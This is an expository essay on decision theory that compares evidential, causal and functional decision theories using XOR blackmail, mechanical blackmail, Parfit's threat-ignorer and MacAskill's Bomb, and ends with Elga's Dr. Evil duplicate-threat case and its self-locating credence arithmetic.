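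Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they prefer a case of their own that needs no exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will torture a man called John if it lands tails and let him go if it lands heads. First they keep him in a cell for two rounds and show him a red or green light in each. The light is red with 90 per cent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, so he can't tell which round he is in, but he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

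John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his chance of torture is 90 per cent. If he is someone who pays, red is a weaker sign of torture, since this may be the second round and the light may be red only because he rigged it in the first.

The size of the effect depends on how John should reason about which round he is in. On one minority view about self-locating belief (belief about who, where or when one is), he learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once, and paying makes no difference to his chance of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this by making one light bright and the other dim, in an order decided by a second coin, so that he never has the same experience twice. Paying then lowers his chance of torture from 90 per cent to about 86.7 per cent. If torture is as bad as losing $1,000, as it was in the town, this reduction is worth about $33 to an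 evidential decision theorist, so he pays.

Yet the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. John's dollar can only buy more red lights, which make each one less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a woman with migraines whose biotech company warns her the day before each attack. She pays the company extra for false alarms so that the real warnings won't sound so bad. Evidential decision theory wouldn't tell her to buy the false alarms, since they don't reduce her migraines. But learning that she had already bought them would be good news for her, and John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

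The tickle defence fails here too, because it matters whether John pays, not what he feels beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would probably change the verdict. They are sceptical of such requirements because in some problems no act is ratifiable, and they say their target is the classic form of the theory.

Evidentialists don't seem to have published a reply to John's case. Arif Ahmed, one of the main defenders of evidential decision theory, had earlier proposed calling a theory "ostrich-like" only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, say by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this and decline to argue about the word. That seems fair, because John has wasted his dollar under either definition.

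Other critics have tried to turn the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against evidentialists. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives a case meant to show that evidentialists end up poorer, but Isaacs and Levinstein object that his two agents have different beliefs about what they will do, and so don't face the same problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives another such case but warns that for almost any two theories, someone can invent a problem in which one does better on average. If he is right, the payers' $100.2 million isn't conclusive by itself. It is harder to excuse them for paying to prevent scandals when they have just as many as the refusers.

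Critics have disagreed about how damaging this is. In 2017 Soares and Levinstein called the counterexamples to both evidential and causal decision theory "fatal". When a philosophy journal published the paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the abstract no longer used the word.

### Is it blackmail?

The predictor doesn't threaten to harm the homeowner if she refuses to pay, as a blackmailer normally would. He didn't put the termites in the house, he won't add any if she refuses, and he can't remove them if she pays. Yudkowsky himself objects to the name in *Termite dilemma* because people don't normally understand blackmail this way.

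A refuser is no worse off with the predictor's letter than without it, and she may even benefit. The predictor writes to refusers only when they have termites, perhaps to build up his credibility with people who pay, so the letter gives them a free and completely reliable warning. A payer also gets reliable information, since the letter comes only when her house is clean, but she pays $1,000 for it because she thinks of her payment as making the news good.

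The scheme is closer to a confidence trick than to extortion, although the predictor never lies. A reputation for refusing stops him from collecting $1,000 from homeowners whose houses are sound, but it can't protect anyone from termites, because he doesn't control which houses get them.

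## A blackmail letter sent only to those who would pay

In *mechanical blackmail*, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, the blackmailer can harm his victim, unlike the predictor who writes about termites. He has information that incriminates them both, and he has written a computer program that will publish it on the internet unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he can't stop it. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000.

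He wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he first predicts, with perfect accuracy, what the victim would do if he blackmailed her. He runs the program, which sends her a letter, if and only if he predicts that she would pay. Once she has the letter, should she pay?

### Paying to stop the program

The causal decision theorist pays. The town's residents couldn't change the torture schedule by paying, but her payment stops the program, so she can lose $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The evidential decision theorist also pays because, given that she has the letter, paying means losing $1,000 and refusing means losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so he knows he can safely blackmail both.

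Each of them would have been better off as someone who refuses. If either had known the blackmailer was coming, she would have paid up to $1,000 to bind herself to refuse, since he would then have left her alone. The causal decision theorist would have wanted to do this only before he made his prediction. Afterwards, binding herself couldn't stop him from starting the program, and it might stop her from switching it off.

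The functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the letter. She treats it as an input to her decision procedure and compares what would follow from each possible output. She loses $1,000 if the output is "pay", because the blackmailer foresaw that and ran the program, but nothing if it is "refuse", because he foresaw that and never ran it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that she is ignoring the letter, since without it her procedure would have a different input. They think she should allow that she might have seen something different if she had acted differently.

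A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends such a letter to anyone who would refuse, so nobody ever refuses one. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He finds it strange that FDT evaluates refusing by looking only at situations in which the victim has no letter to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think causal decision theorists can't fairly object to odd hypotheticals, because in a deterministic world a person can perform only one act, yet causal decision theorists choose by imagining that they perform others. However, causal decision theorists do imagine performing the act they are evaluating, which FDT does not do in this case.

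### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

A fallible blackmailer will sometimes write to someone who refuses, and she will then lose the $1,000,000. Suppose he is right with probability *a*, whether the victim is someone who would pay or someone who would refuse. A person with a policy of paying gets the letter when he judges her correctly, and it costs her *c*. A person with a policy of refusing gets it when he misjudges her, and it costs her *H*. Judged in advance, the expected losses are:

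- a policy of paying: *a* × *c*
- a policy of refusing: (1 − *a*) × *H*

Refusing is the better policy when (1 − *a*) × *H* is less than *a* × *c*, or equivalently when

*a* / (1 − *a*) > *H* / *c*

The left-hand side is the odds that the blackmailer is right, and the right-hand side is how many times worse the punishment is than the payment. Here *H* is 1,000 times *c*, so the odds must be better than 1,000 to 1, which means he must be right more than about 99.9 per cent of the time.

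| Blackmailer's accuracy | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Better policy | Largest demand worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 | Pay | about $10,100 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 | Pay, by $1 | about $1,001 |
| 99.95% | $999.50 | $500 | Refuse | about $500 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 | Refuse | about $100 |

So a functional decision theorist pays a blackmailer who is right 99 per cent of the time, even if he writes only to people he expects to pay. That accuracy is ample for her to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it isn't enough for her to refuse this demand. She is known for resisting extortion, but she does so only when blackmailers hardly ever make mistakes or demand a lot compared with the harm they threaten.

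In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer never misjudges people who would pay, but he has a 0.09 per cent chance of wrongly expecting payment from someone who would refuse. People who would pay always lose $1,000, while those who would refuse lose $900 on average, so a functional decision theorist refuses. The break-even error rate is 0.1 per cent, almost the same as when he errs equally often about both groups. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011 per cent, but this looks like a misprint, because refusing would then cost her only $110 on average. At 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost her $1,100, so she would pay.

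As the last column of the table shows, followers of CDT and EDT will pay anything short of $1,000,000 once a letter has come. The functional decision theorist has a much lower limit, but it rises as the blackmailer becomes less accurate. This gives a blackmailer who wants more money from her a strange incentive to seem less accurate.

Actual carelessness would lose him money, because publication hurts him too. He gains $1,000 if she pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so he should run the program only when he is more than 99.9 per cent sure she will pay. Suppose he is 99 per cent accurate and half of his possible victims would pay. When he predicts that someone will pay, he can be only 99 per cent sure, so running the program would lose him $9,010 on average. At that accuracy, blackmailing anyone would be worthwhile only if more than about 91 per cent of his possible victims would pay.

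A blackmailer who doesn't mind publication has much less reason to be selective. If he writes to everyone, the functional decision theorist pays like everybody else.

### Acting on a useful disposition

Suppose the blackmailer is 99.99 per cent accurate, so refusing is clearly the better policy, and he mistakenly writes to a woman who follows it. Critics of FDT can accept all the figures in the table and still say that she should pay. Her disposition to refuse was good for her, but refusing now would cost her $999,000 more than paying.

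This objection is older than FDT. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, raised it against David Gauthier, with whom he had been arguing since the 1980s. Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit us more. He thought that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions, so others will exclude a purely self-interested person from agreements that would have benefited her, and she would do better to be trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that keeping such agreements is rational, because an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. He called his theory constrained maximisation. As Darwall explains, Gauthier claimed both that people would do well to believe the theory and that it is correct.

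In one of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, since the robber may kill the whole family to avoid getting caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks it was rational to take the drug but that these acts are irrational. Gauthier replied that they are useful, since they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber watched the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the beating and burning achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view they would still be rational, which is very hard to believe.

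FDT can avoid this conclusion. The robber gives up because he expects the man to ignore his threats, and he doesn't care what happens to the manuscripts. A functional decision theorist would have a reason to keep the safe shut but no reason to burn anything.

Parfit's other example is harder for her. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb that would kill them both, and he enslaves the other by threatening to set it off. The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who ignores threats whatever the consequences. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

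Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die. FDT can also imply this if such lapses are rare enough, for the same reason that it implies some people should refuse the blackmailer's letter. But Gauthier later decided that an agent should act on a disposition only while she has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. The threat-ignorer no longer has reason to believe this, so he may hand over the coconut.

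Parfit then changed the example so that becoming a threat-ignorer had once saved the man's life. The disposition has still been good for him on balance, so on Gauthier's revised view it is again rational for him to refuse and die, even if a rescue party has just landed and he will be free as soon as he gives up the coconut. Gauthier could say that a disposition makes an act rational only if it is still useful at the time of the act. Parfit pointed out that this would also make it rational to break a promise whenever one could do so secretly and profitably, which Gauthier had set out to deny. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier still defended keeping costly assurances but no longer defended carrying out failed threats.

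In FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the position that Gauthier gave up. By his revised standard, the woman who received the blackmailer's letter by mistake should pay, because her policy of refusing is about to cost her $1,000,000 and a policy of paying would have cost her at most $1,000. Parfit also thought that even Gauthier had to admit that the threat-ignorer should try to lose his disposition once the bomber has threatened him. Yudkowsky and Soares deny the equivalent claim about the letter. Their functional decision theorist would not want to become a causal decision theorist temporarily, because blackmailers can predict that anyone who would do so will pay.

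Gauthier also argued, in discussing nuclear deterrence, that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, one can't consistently call the retaliation irrational. David Lewis disagreed, holding that it could be rational to intend to retaliate and irrational to do it. Parfit agreed with Lewis. He thought a useful policy needs only the intention or disposition, and the harmful acts that follow are "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

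A predictor makes it harder to separate the two. Intending to refuse won't deter him if he predicts that his victim will give in when the letter arrives. To be protected, she has to be someone who really would refuse. But Parfit could accept this too, because he allowed that it can be best if a person is going to act irrationally. He could say that it is best for the woman to be someone who will refuse, and that she acts irrationally when she does.

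FDT does escape another objection that Parfit reports, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan made to Gauthier. Gauthier originally argued that, by the standards of the ordinary theory of self-interest, people should believe his theory instead. Kagan answered that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe by its standards. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to derive FDT from a rival theory, because they argue directly that its followers end up with more of what they want.

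### One dollar to avoid ruin

In Schwarz's example, a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The man is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so he has no reputation to protect. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay, and he calls FDT's recommendation to refuse "insane". FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

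A defender of FDT who commented on the post correctly objected that FDT says to pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, *H* is a million times *c*, and FDT says to refuse only when the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. If he is right 99.99 per cent of the time, FDT tells the man to hand over his dollar. Schwarz replied that some fallible blackmailer would still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing him. One such case is enough for Schwarz's argument against FDT, so the objection doesn't answer it.

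Defenders can also say that refusers do better overall. Suppose a million people have a policy of paying and a million have a policy of refusing. A blackmailer whose predictions are 99.99 per cent accurate demands $1,000 under threat of a $1,000,000 loss. He writes to 999,900 of the payers and 100 of the refusers. On average, payers lose $999.90 and refusers lose $100. Among those who received a letter, though, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each.

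Schwarz thinks a decision theory should give good results in the problem an agent faces, however the agent came to face it. He grants that an engineer building an agent would also care about which problems it is likely to meet. In XOR blackmail, counting only the people who received a letter was misleading, because the refusers among them would have had termites whether they paid or not. Here, each of the 100 refusers who received a letter could have stopped the program for $1,000. Comparing only letter-holders is therefore less misleading in this case, though it leaves out the 999,900 refusers who never heard from the blackmailer.

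Another reply, which a reader quoted to Schwarz, came from dxu, a user of the web forum LessWrong. According to dxu, Schwarz wrongly assumes that the person holding the letter is real, when she might be a hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is considering, and her decision determines which she is. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. That seems right, since a hypothetical person doesn't wonder whether to pay. But he could be wrong if the blackmailer makes his predictions by running simulations that have experiences of their own.

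Schwarz also doubts that anybody needs FDT to be safe from blackmail. A causal decision theorist who is proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to giving in will refuse too, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. But her pride has to outweigh the $999,000 she could save by paying, and it may also make her refuse a blackmailer who writes to everyone, even though paying him is the right choice under FDT. The commenter who raised the question of small demands also complained that Schwarz's solution blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for achieving them.

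Schwarz says neither side can prove from neutral premises that its judgement about the $1 is right, and he doesn't claim that his example refutes FDT.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) tried to supply a premise that everyone should accept, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring about should choose the act with the best outcome. She has no uncertainty left for a theory of expected utility to deal with.

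In his example, an agent chooses between two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will slowly burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and so the bomb is in Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

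Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. MacAskill says FDT tells the agent to take Left, because if her procedure had produced "Left", it would have produced "Left" in the simulation too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Even if death were as bad as losing a trillion trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left would have an expected cost of only $1.

A comment under MacAskill's post points out that he doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw that Left was empty, it would have taken Left for free, and the predictor would have learned nothing about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. FDT could then recommend Right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

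With that change, the problem has the same structure as mechanical blackmail. The bomb normally appears only to people who would pay $100 on seeing it, just as the letter normally goes only to people who would pay $1,000 on reading it. Someone with a policy of taking Left sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake, and the bomb then kills her. The condition for refusing to pay is also the same, and here it holds as long as death is less than about a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

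*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that the agent should take Left. People who would take Left almost never see a bomb and nearly always save $100. The post quotes a comment that compares MacAskill to someone who sees a plane crash and calls the passengers morons for boarding it, instead of judging them by what they knew at the time.

The comparison assumes what the two sides disagree about. The passengers boarded before they knew the plane would crash, but the agent has already seen the bomb. She is more like a passenger who knows her plane is going down and refuses a parachute because people who refuse parachutes tend to get safer planes.

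*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, explains why FDT recommends Left, but MacAskill already understood this. One comment on the defence says that the scenario is "almost completely not real" if the agent's policy is to take Left. This repeats dxu's argument, and Schwarz's answer applies to it too.

Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, gave a more careful reply under MacAskill's post. He thinks the description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the situations that process could produce. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that the predictor could have left the Left box empty. Demski therefore recommends the ex ante optimal policy, which is clearly to take Left.

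MacAskill objected to judging choices by earlier beliefs. Suppose a woman thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Surely she shouldn't order avocado just because it looked better before she tasted them. Demski answered that the best policy in advance was to order whichever she turned out to prefer, so by his standard she should also order hummus. Demski is right about the sandwich, but the agent who can see the bomb may still ask why she should care about probabilities that no longer describe her situation.

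A defender of FDT might try to show that Guaranteed Payoffs is itself costly. Suppose a predictor offers a woman a bet in which she wins $2,000 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $1,000 if it lands tails. Nobody can make her pay if she loses, and the predictor will pay her winnings only if he foresees that she would have paid her losses. Someone who would pay gains $500 on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor never pays her when she wins.

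MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether an act is right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing acts. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better with rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have mostly described a good decision procedure but presented it as a rival to CDT and EDT, which are criteria of rightness. He prefers a "global" causal decision theory that evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. Under this theory, paying a blackmailer can be the right act even though it is best to be someone who refuses, at least when other people can tell what kind of person one is.

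This would satisfy most people deciding what sort of agent to become or build, because they could still choose one that refuses. It doesn't settle what someone should do once she has received the letter. Under global causal decision theory, she should pay if she can bring herself to, but under FDT she should refuse.

### What counts as a model of the victim

A functional decision theorist has a reason to refuse a blackmailer, even an accurate one, only if his prediction depends on her decision procedure. MacAskill thinks that most predictions don't. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Similarly, a blackmailer might know only that people from a certain town tend to pay. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that FDT behaves like CDT in such cases, so a functional decision theorist from that town would pay him.

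MacAskill also thinks that there is no sharp line between modelling someone and relying on a statistical pattern. In a series of predictors, each slightly more like a model of the agent than the one before, FDT would suddenly change its recommendation at some point, although nothing important had changed. The reply in defence of FDT is that its recommendation depends on whether the prediction and the agent's choice depend on the same function, not on how much the predictor resembles the agent. But that question seems likely to have borderline cases too.

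There may be no definite answer to whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure. MacAskill argues that the answer depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor's symbols. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one except that it puts a minus sign in front of positive answers and leaves it off negative ones. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the two calculators compute different things. If it means "positive" in that country, they compute the same thing and write it differently.

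According to the defence, both calculators work out the ordinary sum, and the foreign one then performs an extra step. This describes the two machines reasonably well, but it isn't the general account that MacAskill asked for. He warned that most existing accounts allow a single physical process to run a great many algorithms at once. On such an account, a functional decision theorist who imagines refusing might have to imagine changes to many other things besides the blackmailer's prediction.

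### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no decision theory does best in every problem, but they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this isn't yet a precise definition. Suppose someone has a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the functional decision theorist always suffers it, while followers of other theories may escape. They think that each theorist should play against a copy of herself instead, but they don't know how to make such adjustments in general.

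Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it excludes anything outside the agent's control, a causal decision theorist will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz thinks FDT may do better in many fair problems, but only on a reading designed to suit it. MacAskill adds that even the familiar examples can't settle the matter, because the rival theories disagree about how to calculate expected utility.

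Schwarz also gives an example where he thinks FDT does badly. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children. A man in the same position who follows CDT has none and lives more happily.

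One commenter argued that the father can't have faced exactly the same choice unless his own father had faced it too, and so on back forever. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced it. Another commenter called the comparison unfair because the two men don't face the same problem. The follower of FDT would never have existed if he chose to be childless, whereas the follower of CDT risks nothing by choosing the same.

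But a causal decision theorist could make the same complaint about mechanical blackmail, where people who would pay and people who would refuse don't face the same problem either. The blackmailer sends the letter to nearly all of the payers and hardly any of the refusers. The case is still fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because he responds only to whether his victim would pay.

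## Dr. Evil and the tortured duplicate

Every threat so far has relied on a predictor. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes one that needs only a perfect copy of the victim.

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. He gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. In it, the PDF explains that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering in the next ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

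The PDF can't hurt Dr. Evil on the moon, but the man reading the message may be Dup. Elga imagines him reasoning in two ways. He might think that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in exactly the state he is in, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and refuses, he will be tortured, and his plans aren't worth that risk, so he should surrender. Or he might reason, as Dr. Evil could have before the message came, that he is certain he is Dr. Evil and doesn't care what happens to any duplicates. A duplicate would be equally certain and would be wrong, but he would consider that the duplicate's bad luck. Elga argues that he should surrender.

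### Memories that both men have

Dr. Evil knows that one man is on the moon and another is in a laboratory, and he knows what both are doing, but he doesn't know which of them he is. *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Egan and Titelbaum 2022) retells the philosopher John Perry's well-known example of this kind of ignorance. An amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he could learn both by heart without realising that he is the man in the biography or that he is in that library.

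Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but this gives him no reason to think that he is Dr. Evil, because Dup remembers it too. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember waking earlier, but this gives him no reason to think that it is 1:00, because he wouldn't remember it at 2:00 either.

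The reader of the message can still trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, but he shouldn't assume that the life was his own. Elga imagines someone with transplanted memories of another person's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She should believe that somebody held the bear, but not that she did.

### Equal confidence within one world

Elga uses *centred worlds* to work out how confident Dr. Evil should be. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, and a centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked, to show who and when one is. Elga's principle, Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where credence means degree of belief. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked people could not tell their states apart.

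Elga's principle applies only within a single possible world. Without this restriction, it would have the absurd result that you must think it just as likely that you are a brain in a vat, receiving fake experiences of an ordinary life, as that you are living that life. A world where your whole life is fake is a different possible world from the one you believe you live in, so the principle lets you consider it much less plausible.

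The case is different if you are already sure that your own world contains such a brain. Elga repeats a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. The man notices that the brains all get their experiences from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of the brains are in the same state as he is, then under Indifference he should be confident that he is one of them.

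Dr. Evil and Dup live in the same world and are in indistinguishable states, so whoever reads the message should be 50 per cent confident that he is Dup.

### A coin and a coma

Elga's argument for equal confidence begins with a man called Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him while he sleeps. In the morning, Al and his duplicate will wake in indistinguishable states. Elga adds a biased coin, which has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al however it lands, so the toss shouldn't affect how confident Al is about who he is. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes:

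- His confidence in heads should be 10 per cent, since he knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
- If he then learned that he was Al, his confidence in heads should stay at 10 per cent, since the duplication happens in the same way after heads and after tails.
- If he instead learned that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his confidence in heads should again stay at 10 per cent.

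The information in the last of these claims can be called the *mixed clue*. Together the claims imply that Al should be equally confident of being either man. Let *x* be his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al. For heads to stay at 10 per cent when he learns that he is Al, "tails and Al" must be nine times as likely as "heads and Al", so it has probability 9*x*. For heads to stay at 10 per cent when he gets the mixed clue, "tails and duplicate" must also have probability 9*x*. The two tails possibilities add up to 90 per cent, so 18*x* is 90 per cent and *x* is 5 per cent. That leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate".

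| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

The claim about the mixed clue is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with a case he calls Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they wake only one of the two. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes therefore has the mixed clue. Elga thinks this person should still be only 10 per cent confident in heads, because someone was going to wake in exactly this state however the coin landed.

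A man who trusted his memories completely would disagree. He would wake, remember being Al and conclude with relief that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate, who wakes nine times in ten, would reason the same way. Elga considers this reasoning plainly mistaken. He also rejects the intermediate view that Al's memories should raise his confidence in heads slightly above 10 per cent. In an appendix, he extends the argument from Al to any pair of similar centred worlds.

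### Surrendering without a predictor

Suppose Dr. Evil cares only about himself. Giving up his plans would be as bad for him as losing $100,000 (*c*), and being tortured would be as bad as losing $1,000,000 (*H*). Dup has no bomb, so he loses nothing by surrendering.

| | He is Dr. Evil | He is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| He surrenders | $100,000 | $0 |
| He refuses | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Let *p* be his probability of being Dup. His expected losses are:

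- surrender: (1 − *p*) × $100,000
- refuse: *p* × $1,000,000

When *p* is one half, he expects to lose $50,000 by surrendering and $500,000 by refusing. Surrendering is better whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

Dr. Evil can't change whether he is Dup, so *p* is the same for both options. But if he is Dup, surrendering causes the PDF to spare him. The causal decision theorist therefore surrenders to the PDF, although she refused to pay the town's predictor, whose torture schedule she couldn't affect. The evidential decision theorist surrenders too. Dr. Evil and Dup will presumably make the same choice, so surrendering gives him no evidence about which of them he is.

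### Before the duplication

If Dr. Evil had learned of the PDF's plan a day early, he would have been certain that he was the man on the moon, whom the PDF can't hurt. Surrendering would cost that man $100,000, and refusing would cost him nothing. He would therefore have paid up to $100,000 to bind himself to refuse, perhaps by wrecking the controls he would need to surrender. The PDF would then have had to wreck Dup's controls too, to keep the two men's experiences the same, and it would have tortured Dup when he failed to surrender.

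Once the message came, he would regret giving up his controls, even though he had known a day earlier exactly what the message would be. Working controls would let him reduce his expected loss from $500,000 to $50,000, so he would pay up to $450,000 to get them back.

In mechanical blackmail, a victim who binds herself to refuse gains because the blackmailer then leaves her alone. If the PDF is going to make Dup anyway, binding himself protects Dr. Evil only from his own later decision to surrender. Binding himself appeals to him only because he doesn't mind if Dup is tortured. If he cared equally about both men, then both before and after the message he would want them to surrender, because refusing would bring a total loss of $1,000,000 and surrendering a total loss of $100,000.

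It is therefore unclear which policy is best ex ante. Refusing is best for Dr. Evil before the duplication, but surrendering is best for somebody who knows only that he is one of the two men. A functional decision theorist would have to decide which standpoint to use. If he chooses the policy that is best for the original Dr. Evil, he refuses, even though he may be the duplicate who is tortured for it.

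Some philosophers would blame Dr. Evil's regrets on his inability to bind himself, not on the theory he follows. In a paper about puzzles involving infinitely many decisions, Frank Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne argued that it doesn't count against a decision rule if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this claim, which he thinks has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. Schwarz has some sympathy with Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's conclusion that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. But binding wouldn't help everyone in this case, because Dup would also be bound and would be tortured as a result.

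### The brain race

Dr. Evil could also prepare for the threat by making copies of his own. Elga imagines him installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same subjective state as he is and facing torture if it ever surrenders. When the PDF's message came, he would think that he was probably one of these brains, so he would refuse. But the PDF could prevent this by making thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could respond by making millions. Elga calls this a "brain race", a term he credits to Stephanie Lewis.

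Let *n* be the number of copies the PDF will torture for refusing, and let *m* be the number that Dr. Evil's machines will torture for surrendering. If all the punishments are equally bad, each reader's expected losses are:

- surrender: (*c* + *m* × *H*) / (1 + *n* + *m*)
- refuse: (*n* × *H*) / (1 + *n* + *m*)

Surrendering is better when *n* − *m* is greater than *c* / *H*. With the sums above, *c* / *H* is a tenth, so Dr. Evil surrenders if the PDF has even one more copy than he does, and refuses if they have equal numbers.

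| PDF's copies | Dr. Evil's copies | Expected loss from surrendering | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $50,000 | $500,000 | Surrender |
| 1 | 300 | about $993,700 | about $3,300 | Refuse |
| 5,000 | 300 | about $56,600 | about $943,200 | Surrender |
| 5,000 | 2,000,000 | about $997,500 | about $2,500 | Refuse |

The PDF could succeed against an unprepared Dr. Evil even if he cared much more about his plans than about avoiding torture. If giving up his plans were as bad for him as losing $10,000,000, the PDF would need only eleven copies. Either side could make its torture worse instead of making more copies.

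A referee for Elga's paper objected that Dr. Evil's protection would undermine itself, because his only reason to believe the brains exist is that he remembers making them. If he trusts that memory, he should also believe that he is their maker and not one of them. Elga answers, as he does for the childhood memories, that the memory is reliable about what Dr. Evil did but not about whether the person remembering is Dr. Evil.

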